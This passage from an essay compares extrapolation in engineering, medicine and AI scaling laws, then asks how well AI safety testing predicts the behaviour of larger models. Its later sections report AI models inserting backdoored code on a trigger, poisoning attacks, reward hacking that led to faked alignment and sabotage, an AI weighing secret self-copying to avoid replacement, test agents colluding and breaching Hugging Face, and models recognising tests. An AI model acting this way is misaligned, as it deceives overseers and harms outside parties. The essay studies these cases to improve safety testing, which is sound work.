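*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) argues that this example was unusually favourable. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed liver cancer, and the question was whether the aflatoxins were a cause or hepatitis B, common in the same populations, explained the cancers. Testers more often have to predict the effect of something the target has never encountered.

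Khosrowi, who is mainly concerned with economic policy, gives the example of free bed nets treated with insecticide. The nets reduce malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever had a net, statistics from there can't show what people would do with one. Researchers can still check parts of the mechanism by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use the nets.

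TeGenero also checked parts of the mechanism, but it did not check which cells carried the receptor, which was where the species differed. Steel's method therefore depends on a good guess about where the differences are, and nobody could have made such a guess about thalidomide in 1957.

Sometimes the difference that matters is social rather than biological. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that cut severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Both programmes targeted mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and a mother-in-law often ran the household. Families also gave some of the extra food to other members. Howick and colleagues conclude that knowing the mechanism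 can reduce the problem of extrapolation but can't remove it.

### How similar does the test system have to be?

LaFollette and Shanks are more pessimistic about animals. In LaFollette and Shanks (1995), *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, they accept that animal experiments can suggest ideas about people but doubt that they can test those ideas. For that, they require that the animal and the human have no differences that affect the result, and they argue that researchers can be confident of this only after testing people. (*Evaluating animal models*, a later paper, calls their way of classifying animal models influential but flawed.)

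Two species can do the same job in different ways. Humans, rats and pigs can all dispose of phenol, a toxic chemical. Humans process about 80 percent of it by attaching sulphate, compared with 45 percent in rats, while pigs mostly use another route. Even where two species share part of a mechanism, that part may work differently if it depends on parts they don't share.

The warning is sound, but the requirement seems too strict. Froude's models had too much friction for their size, but he knew this and could correct for it. LaFollette and Shanks would reply that toxicologists have no equivalent calculation, since differences in metabolism don't simply follow from body size. They are right, and as TeGenero's safety factor of 160 shows, a numerical correction can do little when the animal lacks the reaction altogether. Their doubts are therefore strongest when a company relies on one species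 to show that a new compound is safe, and weaker when researchers have compared the important stages, as they did with aflatoxins.

Replacing animals doesn't remove the circularity either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hunter argued in 2008 that drug developers will need fewer animals only once they understand most of the basic biology, and that gaining this understanding will itself take extensive animal research.

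### Are the disasters a biased sample?

Seven of the nine cases went badly wrong. This is higher than the usual failure rate because failures such as bridge collapses lead to inquiries, while projects that work as expected are rarely written about. Some of the successful projects may also have ignored several of the seven conditions.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects lack a certain condition, and 3 percent of those 900 fail. Of the other 100, 3 percent would also fail if the condition made no difference, but only 1 percent would fail if it cut the risk by two-thirds.

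| | Condition makes no difference | Condition cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 900 projects without it | 27 | 27 |
| Failures among the 100 projects with it | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all failures that lacked it | 90% | 96% |

Nearly all of the failures would lack the condition whether or not it made extrapolation more reliable, so someone who studied only the failures could easily overestimate its importance.

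Scientific journals have the opposite bias. LaFollette and Shanks give the example of a researcher who wants to study high blood pressure in hamsters but finds that hamsters can't develop it. The researcher probably won't publish this, so anyone who counts published successes will overrate animal research. They quote a 1906 critic of patent medicines who saw the same problem with testimonials, since people who died after taking a medicine couldn't write one.

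What researchers count can matter as much as what gets published. The philosopher Ronald Giere wrote that all of the roughly 30 chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. But another researcher, who counted only long-term feeding and inhalation studies in rats and mice, found that these had detected just 12 of 26 known human carcinogens. LaFollette and Shanks cite this count with a separate finding that rodents developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to people. Together, the two figures would mean that a positive test makes a chemical less likely to be dangerous, which is hard to believe. The samples were small and probably unrepresentative. *Are animal models as good as we think?* claims that animal studies on average fail to predict human responses accurately, but that average also depends on which studies and responses it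 includes.

Researchers can partly avoid these biases by collecting cases whether or not they ended in disaster. The comparison of 78 sea trials with towing-tank predictions and the count of 16 large HIV trials both use cases collected this way, and they support the table's marks for ships and for surrogate endpoints that nobody has checked against outcomes. Comparable counts are much harder to find for breakwaters, footbridges or small chemical plants.

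For the failed cases, the better evidence is the explanation of each failure. The model blocks used to test the Sines breakwater were too strong for their size, which would be true even if every other breakwater had survived. But explanations of individual failures can't show how common failure is. Serious harm is rare in early trials with healthy volunteers, and someone who had read only about the London and Rennes trials would expect it to be much more common.

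## Whether AI scaling laws can do the work of similitude laws

A shipyard can use Froude's law to convert test results from a 4-metre model directly to a 100-metre ship. AI developers also have formulas that relate small systems to large ones, called scaling laws, which they use to decide how large an AI model to train and predict how well it will perform. If scaling laws worked like Froude's law, a developer could test a small AI model and calculate how safe a large one would be.

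### Loss, size and data

A scaling law usually predicts loss, the measure of error that developers try to reduce during training. For a language model, loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of one) that came next. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.97, or about 14 percent.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law as developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training text or computing power. They advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train a bigger model. A developer with ten times the computing power would train a model with about 5.5 times as many parameters on 1.8 times as much text.

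Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in 2022. They trained over 400 AI models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite AI model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so they trained an AI model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter.

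The disagreement came largely from how the two groups had measured and trained their AI models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises two later investigations. According to the first, much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's group left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. According to the second, it arose from how the group counted the computation in the last layer and from two choices about how to train small AI models. These details were small, but they changed the advice on how to use a very large amount of computation.

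### One prediction, two sets of coefficients

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat Hoffmann's fit. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. Their coefficients differed noticeably from the originals:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
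| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the newer coefficients, the predicted loss for Chinchilla (N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion) is 1.97. N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the penalty for finite size is 482.01/5,915, or 0.081. D^0.3658 is about 27,700, which makes the penalty for finite data 0.075. The predicted loss is the sum of these two penalties and E.

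The same calculation for a smaller and a much larger AI model shows where the two fits disagree:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 7 trillion (hypothetical) | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |

At one billion parameters, well inside the range that Hoffmann's group tested, the fits agree to two decimal places, so a developer who checked them there could not tell which was right. But the fits differ by 0.05 for Chinchilla and by 0.10 for the hypothetical AI model.

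The original fit was worse because Hoffmann's group averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu's group became suspicious partly because the reported uncertainty range was far too narrow, since achieving it would have required over 600,000 training runs.

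The original coefficients imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the refit. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so at the higher ratio Hoffmann's group would have used Chinchilla's compute budget to train a model with about 37 billion parameters on about 2.6 trillion tokens. The group instead followed its other two methods, which had given about 20 tokens per parameter.

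Even a carefully run fit involves some guesswork. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a grid of trial coefficients (4,500 combinations, from the values the paper lists), improves each combination, and keeps the best. The paper calls the limits and spacing of this grid "entirely heuristic".

The fit also depends on which training runs are used. If every AI model gets 20 tokens per parameter, both penalties shrink together, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed to the improvement. Many combinations of coefficients then fit about equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for AI models trained on Wikipedia, the fitted value of A was about 4.3 million when size and data rose together across the runs, but 239 when they varied separately. A different α can offset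 much of this difference inside the tested range, but predictions outside that range may still be wrong.

Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice on how to divide a compute budget was robust.

### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

Developers have also forecast the loss of a particular large AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a fit of the form

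loss = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and b is negative. The researchers fitted it to AI models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

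This extrapolation is impressive, given that a ship is usually only tens of times longer than its model. But developers have little reason to publish forecasts that missed, so one success can't show how often the method works. OpenAI also kept its training methods the same across the series. It warned that some abilities remained hard to predict, including one that had worsened with size before GPT-4 reversed the trend.

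A good forecast of loss also gives very little information about safety, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a larger AI model's probability of producing a harmful token rises from 1 percent to 90 percent in a situation that accounts for one token in 100,000. If the test text contains that token, the loss on it falls by ln 90, or about 4.5. The average loss falls by only 0.000045, which no scaling law is precise enough to detect.

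### Why Froude's law is different

Froude's law follows from dimensional analysis, and it converts wave resistance exactly from a model hull to a ship when their Froude numbers match. AI scaling laws have no such matching condition. Developers measure how loss falls with size, then assume that the same curve continues.

Dimensional analysis can't supply the missing law, because the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the loss have no units. Applying the pi theorem would only return the same three quantities as its dimensionless groups.

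A closer comparison is with Froude's estimate of a ship's friction, which he could only place between two extremes. A developer can also place a larger AI model's loss between two extremes. For the hypothetical model with 7 trillion parameters, the refit predicts a loss of 1.85. The loss would be 1.97 if it stopped falling at Chinchilla's size, and it can't go below 1.82 if the estimate of E is right. These bounds on loss are narrow, but nobody has a similar argument for bounding how often a larger model will deceive its users.

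### Barenblatt's two kinds of similarity

Physicists also use exponents that they have to measure. The mathematician Grigory Barenblatt distinguished two ways a problem can simplify when a dimensionless group is very large or very small.

In complete similarity, the result settles at a fixed value and the group stops mattering. Hydraulic engineers rely on this when a turbulent flow no longer changes with the Reynolds number. In incomplete similarity, the result never settles, but it keeps changing as a power of the group. *A framework for crossover of scaling law as a self-similar solution* (2022) points out that dimensional analysis can't determine the exponents in this second case. (The term is confusingly close to incomplete similitude, the mismatch that causes scale effects in hydraulic models.)

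*Similarity Learning with neural networks* (Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff, 2024) uses the example of friction in a pipe. Dimensional analysis shows that in a smooth pipe, the friction factor, a dimensionless measure of resistance, depends only on the Reynolds number (Re), but it doesn't show how. In slow, orderly flow, physicists can derive from the equations of motion that the friction factor is proportional to 1/Re. In turbulent flow with Re between about 4,000 and 100,000, it is roughly proportional to 1/Re^(1/4), which Blasius found from experiments in 1911.

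An engineer who knew only the first rule could greatly underestimate the friction factor at high Reynolds numbers. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the friction factor is 16/1,000, or 0.016. Extending the same rule to 100,000 gives 0.00016, but Blasius's formula, 0.079/Re^(1/4), gives 0.0044, about 28 times as much. Even perfect measurements in slow flow would not have shown that the exponent changes at higher Reynolds numbers.

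A measured exponent can still be very useful within its range. In rough pipes, the friction factor also depends on the size of the grains on the wall. In 2006 the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld showed that measurements from the 1930s fall close to a single curve if researchers rescale the friction factor and the grain size with the right exponents. Under this rule, as Sanfins and colleagues state it, making the flow 16 times as fast and the grains one-eighth as large should halve the friction factor. Researchers can therefore predict the result of one experiment from another, almost as they can with Froude's law, but the exponents came from data.

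AI scaling laws resemble incomplete similarity because researchers have to measure the exponents α and β, but they lack much of what supports the pipe formulas. Physicists know the equations that govern the flow, and can sometimes use them to find an exponent that dimensional analysis leaves open. *Why dimensional analysis works* (2026) describes how to find the exponents by requiring the solution to be well behaved. Other researchers find them by computer search, as *AI Buckingham* (2026) does for the speed of gas flowing near a wall. Nobody has equally well-established equations for how an AI model learns from text. Researchers also have to measure α and β again when the data change, whereas water obeys the same law in every towing tank.

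### Maximal update parametrization

The closest thing AI has to a similitude law concerns the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes an AI model's parameters. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. The best rate normally changes as a network gets wider (as each layer gets more units), and finding it by trial and error on a very large AI model is too expensive.

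In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed maximal update parametrization, or muP, a set of rules for adjusting each layer's initial weights and learning rate. As the network widens, the rules keep the typical size of the signal inside each layer roughly constant, along with the size of the change that one training step makes to that signal.

In a simplified layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of the signals from all n units in the previous layer. Adam, a common training method, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. These changes tend to line up with the incoming signals, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the unit's total shifts by about nη if the signals have a size of 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the shift is 0.1 at a width of 1,000 but 1 at a width of 10,000. Under muP, the developer sets the learning rate of such a layer in inverse proportion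 to its width, so the wider layer gets a rate of 0.00001 and the shift stays at 0.1.

The developer can therefore find the best base learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one, with muP's rules adjusting it for width. The method matches a quantity between the small and the large system, as engineers match the Froude number when they test a model ship.

For several years this transfer was mainly an observation. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gives what it describes as the first proof, showing that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows.

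The argument is simplest for one training example and one training step. Let y be the correct answer, L the number of layers being trained, and s the average squared size of the input. A very wide network under muP starts with an output of almost zero, and after one step its output is close to

L × s × y × η

The output equals y when η = 1/(Ls), which does not depend on the width. With three layers and s = 1, the best learning rate is one-third. A network of finite width has extra terms in η², η³ and so on, but these shrink as it widens. The η² term falls tenfold when the network becomes 100 times as wide. With the usual initial weights, by contrast, the best rate for the first step falls towards zero as the network widens.

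The proof covers only linear networks, which are far simpler than a chatbot, and only plain gradient descent, the most basic training method. Hayou found that learning rates also transferred in small experiments with non-linear networks and the Adam optimizer. Other researchers have reported that muP worked for AI models as large as GPT-3, but Hayou also cites several papers with mixed results.

Part of the trouble is that real networks grow in more ways than width. Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale*, say that developers still don't know how to scale depth, batch size or the number of training steps in general, and they mention Mamba as a type of network that the theory behind muP does not cover. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures*, argue that treating every layer alike suits simple networks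 but not convolutional or residual ones, in which signals combine or skip layers. For these they derive a learning rate proportional to depth to the power −3/2, so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth the rate.

Developers can check that muP is working by training networks of several widths for a few steps and seeing whether the signals stay the same size across widths. This is a scale series that takes little compute, and Pethick and colleagues recommend it over checking that the best learning rate transfers, which can happen even when some layers aren't learning properly.

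*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) takes the comparison with physics further. The researchers assign a kind of unit to each quantity inside a network, based on how it changes when other quantities are rescaled, and do not let the network add quantities with different units. Training settings from their 51-million-parameter network worked unchanged in networks up to six times as deep. They also tested the design at up to 1 billion parameters. The results are promising for stable training, which the units were meant to improve.

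### An exact conversion

In one case, researchers can convert a small AI model into a large one exactly. *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to widen a network by copying its units and reducing the weights to compensate. Suppose a unit receives a signal of 2 and multiplies it by a weight of 3, which gives 6. If researchers duplicate the unit that sends the signal, the receiving unit gets two signals of 2, each with a weight of 1.5, and the total is still 6. If they also adjust the learning rates correctly, the wide network gives the same outputs as the narrow one at every later step of training.

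The results of any safety test on the narrow network would then hold for the wide one, but only because the wide network can do nothing new. Ma and colleagues add small random changes to the copied weights so that the wide network can use its extra capacity. After that, the two networks no longer match exactly.

A shipyard wants a ship to behave like its scale model, but developers build larger AI models to do things that smaller ones can't. If a perfect similitude law held for behaviour, there would be no reason to build the larger model. Safety testers therefore need something weaker, such as evidence that a particular harmful behaviour changes slowly or predictably while other abilities grow.

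### Measuring safety at several sizes

Zhang, Qu and colleagues looked for such a trend in AI models that plan actions for robots (*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, 2026). In one task, the user asks a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, whereas putting it in a closed drawer is safe. The prompt does not say which actions are dangerous. A program, rather than a human or AI judge, uses fixed rules to check whether each plan is safe.

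The researchers gave 1,044 hard tasks to 23 AI models, 18 of them open ones with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Among the open models, the share of plans that achieved the goal ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent. Safety intention, the share of plans that avoided danger whether or not they worked, ranged only from 37.6 to 56.9 percent. Straight-line fits gave the following trends:

| Share of plans that | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
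|---|---|
| Achieve the goal | 26.8 |
| Achieve the goal safely | 12.0 |
| Achieve the goal dangerously | 14.8 |
| Avoid danger, whether or not they work | 4.5 |

The third figure is the first minus the second. Larger AI models produced more safe plans, but the number of dangerous plans that worked increased even faster, so a tester who counted only safe plans would wrongly conclude that safety improves with size. The small models seldom endangered anyone because their plans seldom worked.

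Safety intention may also have improved more than its flat trend suggests. A small AI model that writes a muddled plan can avoid the dangerous action by accident, and this raises its score. Llama-3.2-3B scored 41.4 percent but produced a working plan in only 0.5 percent of tasks, so some of its score could be accidental.

The series has a more serious weakness as a guide to the effect of size, because the AI models also differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 99.3 percent with its reasoning mode on, in which it works through a problem before answering. With reasoning off, it scored 47.8 points lower, about 51.5 percent, with the same number of parameters. So almost half of the range in planning ability came from something other than size. Comparing AI models from one family is fairer. From the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, working plans rose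 from 0.5 to 52.5 percent and safety intention from 41.4 to 52.0 percent, so the main finding still holds.

Extending the trend would have badly underestimated the scores of closed AI models. At 4.5 points per tenfold increase in size, going from 50 to 80 percent safety intention would take an AI model about 4.6 million times as large. GPT-5, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 81.4 percent, and two of Google's Gemini models scored 73.7 and 71.6. Their developers don't publish their sizes, but they can't be millions of times larger than the open models. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference either, because open models with reasoning stayed below 57 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect a combination of reasoning and the companies' private training methods, but three AI models are too few to establish the cause.

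### A constant number of poisoned documents

A scale series can also show that size hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, but the attack needed nearly the same number of planted documents at each size.

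About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A tester who had studied only the smallest models and assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data would have expected an attack on the largest to need more than 5,000 documents. Testing across model sizes showed that this estimate would have been falsely reassuring.

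This is probably the closest safety research has come to Barenblatt's complete similarity, since the result doesn't seem to depend on the AI model's size. But it is still only an observation, with no theory to predict where it stops holding. The largest AI model in the series was about a fiftieth the size of the largest open model in the robot-planning study. The attacks were also simple, and results for subtler sabotage might depend on model size.

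### Forecasting rare behaviour

Other researchers have extrapolated from limited use of an AI model to much heavier use, instead of from smaller models to larger ones. A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. A test of this size will usually miss a rare harm, as will a drug trial with few volunteers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny, instead of recording only whether the response was harmful. The highest probability in a sample of requests rises as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a request that is unusually likely to produce harm. They found that this rise was regular enough to extrapolate, and their forecasts held for up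 to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

The method is useful for deciding whether to release an AI model that already exists. It assumes that later requests will resemble the sampled ones, and this assumption may fail if people start deliberately searching for requests that work. It also needs the model itself, so it can't forecast how a successor will behave.

### Size is no longer a single measure

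Kaplan and Hoffmann could plot their results against parameters, data or training compute because developers were improving AI models mainly by increasing all three. Since then, developers have found other ways to improve models, such as further training on reasoning problems and letting a model work longer on each answer. The research organisation Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. If so, GPT-5 would appear to the left of GPT-4.5 on a graph of safety against training compute, and a tester extending the line to the right would not reach it.

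## Whether AI safety testing meets the conditions

Froude's towing tank met six of the seven conditions that separated the reliable tests from the others. AI safety testing doesn't fully meet any of them, though it partly meets most. It has an advantage over medicine because developers can repeat the training that produced an AI model.

### Variables, sizes and past predictions

Naval architects comparing two hulls know they need the Froude numbers, but nobody has a complete list of the variables that govern how an AI model behaves. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even the harm rate, the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer, depends on more than the AI model. It also depends on how the testers try to provoke harm, score the answers and choose the prompts, and on what kind of attacker they have in mind. Two developers could therefore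 both report a harm rate of 1 percent for AI models that differ greatly in safety.

Researchers have tested some behaviours in AI models of several sizes, including the poisoning attacks that needed about 250 documents at every size. For *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models of different sizes to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which survived best in the largest models. A developer who had tried the training only on a small model could have overestimated how well it worked. Testing at several sizes is useful, but developers usually want to know about their next model, and they can only test the models they already have.

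Developers could easily do more to compare their predictions with results. A company that trains a new AI model every few months could predict each model's rate of harmful behaviour from its predecessor, then check the prediction. It would soon have a record of predictions and results like a towing tank's. But developers seldom publish such predictions, so outsiders can't tell how wrong the predictions tend to be.

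### AI models with planted faults

*Sleeper Agents* studies a model organism. AI researchers borrowed this term from biology for a model that they study, often after deliberately giving it a fault, to learn about the same fault in other models. Giving the model the fault ensures that the failure can occur in the test system, which was not true of the Sines wave tank.

Some safety researchers argued in 2026 that the term "model organism", borrowed from biology, is misleading. To a biologist, a model organism is a species such as the mouse, which shares an ancestor with humans and evolved in much the same way. An AI model trained to insert security flaws is more like a disease model, such as mice that scientists have altered to develop tumours. Those mice often get cancer while young and otherwise healthy, whereas many human patients are old and have weak immune systems, so a drug that cures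 the mice may do little for those patients. Similarly, *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden fault that researchers had trained into a model, but not that ordinary training would produce such a fault, or that one which arose by accident would be equally hard to remove.

AI developers can rerun training to see how a problem arises, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution to see how a disease does. Researchers at Anthropic did something close to this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave an AI model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's training process. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, feign good behaviour and try to sabotage research code, although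 nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

This is better evidence about future AI models than a planted fault, because much of the harmful behaviour came from training that a developer really uses. The experiment is still partly artificial, since the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks on which cheating was possible. Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat, because they don't have the company's training tasks.

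Some critics expect model organisms to reveal almost nothing about much more capable AI models. They may be right about particular results, such as which safety training removes which fault. A general rule about how training shapes an AI model's aims would be more likely to transfer, but researchers have not yet found a reliable one.

Researchers can also use planted faults to measure how well their tools find faults, rather than how safe an AI model is. This use depends less on whether the planted faults resemble natural ones. Aerospace engineers do something similar when they test a rocket's parts in pressure chambers and on vibrating rigs before a launch. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), one group trained an AI model to pursue a hidden aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could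 only use the model, whereas the others could also examine its internal numbers and training data.

The result suggests that outside testers need more than ordinary access. But a tool can also pass such a test without being able to find other kinds of fault. In one competition to find planted triggers, some methods did well only because most of the triggers were short, simple patterns. A dangerous AI model might not have a trigger like that, so researchers would need to try their tools on many kinds of planted fault.

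### Answers and actions

Many safety evaluations describe a situation briefly to an AI model and ask what it would do. One asks the model to imagine being a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to how AI agents behave. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or sending messages.

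They compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the AI model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent working inside the company would instead receive a jumble of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, file listings and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out on its own that copying itself was an option, and it could take many actions besides answering yes or no.

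A questionnaire is therefore a surrogate endpoint, like the extra heartbeats that doctors counted before CAST. Anyone who relies on one also assumes that the AI model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that their evidence is preliminary and that researchers still have to settle the question by experiment.

The Anthropic experiment is direct evidence for their view. After the AI model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it standard safety training based on chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who had used only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

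Developers also test agents in simulated workplaces and practice networks, which comes much closer than questionnaires to measuring the right thing. These tests are slower and more expensive, so testers can run fewer of them and are less likely to find rare behaviour.

### What 520 clean answers show

Even a test of the right behaviour may be too small. Kaur works through an example with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. Suppose an AI model gives no harmful answers, and the tester wants to know whether its true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or only 1 in 2,000. The chance of a clean result is

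- 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4 percent, if the rate is 1 in 1,000
- 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1 percent, if the rate is 1 in 2,000

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean the result was no evidence. If the tester thought beforehand that the two rates were equally likely, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

The same calculation for other rates shows where a test of this size is useful:

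| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean test at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Probability of the higher rate after a clean test | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 59% | 77% | 44% | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 97% | 49% | About 46,000 |

When harm is rare, the number of prompts in the last column is about 4.6 divided by the higher rate. For a harm that occurs once in a million prompts, that is about 4.6 million prompts.

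Safety benchmarks can still be useful for common harms, where a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. In the top row of the table, a single harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would typically produce about five. But Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

Her example is a hard case for testers because distinguishing a rate from half that rate takes a lot of data. If the alternative were an AI model that never gave a harmful answer, a clean test would lower the probability of the 1 in 1,000 rate to 37 percent instead of 44, which is still weak evidence. The method used for drug trials gives an upper limit of about 1 in 170 on the harm rate after 520 clean answers.

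Testers can learn more from each attempt by searching for harmful behaviour instead of working through a fixed list. Suppose a team finds such behaviour in 90 percent of dangerous AI models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so one unsuccessful search provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in Kaur's main example. A team that found harmful behaviour in 90 percent of both kinds would learn nothing from an unsuccessful search, even though its success rate against dangerous models would be the same.

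These percentages are invented, and measuring the real ones is difficult because testers would need AI models they already knew to be dangerous. This is the extrapolator's circle again. AI models with planted faults are probably the best available substitute.

### Small steps and the July 2026 breach

In *The Right Stuff for AI* (December 2023), O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, proposed that AI developers borrow envelope expansion from test pilots. The results of each step would set limits on how people may use an AI system. Software could enforce those limits or warn an operator when the system crosses one. For example, a developer might first let an AI model suggest changes to a program, then make them in an isolated copy, and only later change the live program.

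O'Connor acknowledges that an AI system's envelope would have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and would keep changing if the system went on learning. An AI system can also produce different outputs from the same input, so it may misbehave well inside its limits, whereas an aircraft that flew safely at 300 knots yesterday will almost certainly do so today.

Developers can widen access gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but some risks arise before any release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists three in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025): thieves could steal the AI model, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue harmful aims of its own during training or internal use. METR also notes that training is harder to reverse than release, because even if a developer stops using an AI model, someone could steal it as long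 as a copy exists. METR therefore recommends testing earlier, at least before a company uses an AI model widely in its own work.

In July 2026 a safety test itself did harm. While OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could attack computer systems, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought they did mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

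OpenAI had no warning of the kind that falling damping gives a flight test crew. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The breach also shows a difference from chemical testing. T2's second reaction could do little damage in a small sealed cell. An AI model under test has all its abilities, and only the test environment keeps it from using them on the outside world. The more capable the model, the stronger that environment has to be, and testers may not learn that it is too weak until an agent escapes.

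Testing worked better two months later. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on a bad result before the public could use the system, whereas Gulfstream failed to act when its aircraft rolled unexpectedly.

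Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra did not remove the risks that METR describes, because OpenAI had already trained the model. The decision is also weak evidence that testing would catch a better-hidden problem, since the model misbehaved openly enough for the testers to notice.

### AI models that recognise a test

Unlike a ship's hull in a towing tank, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

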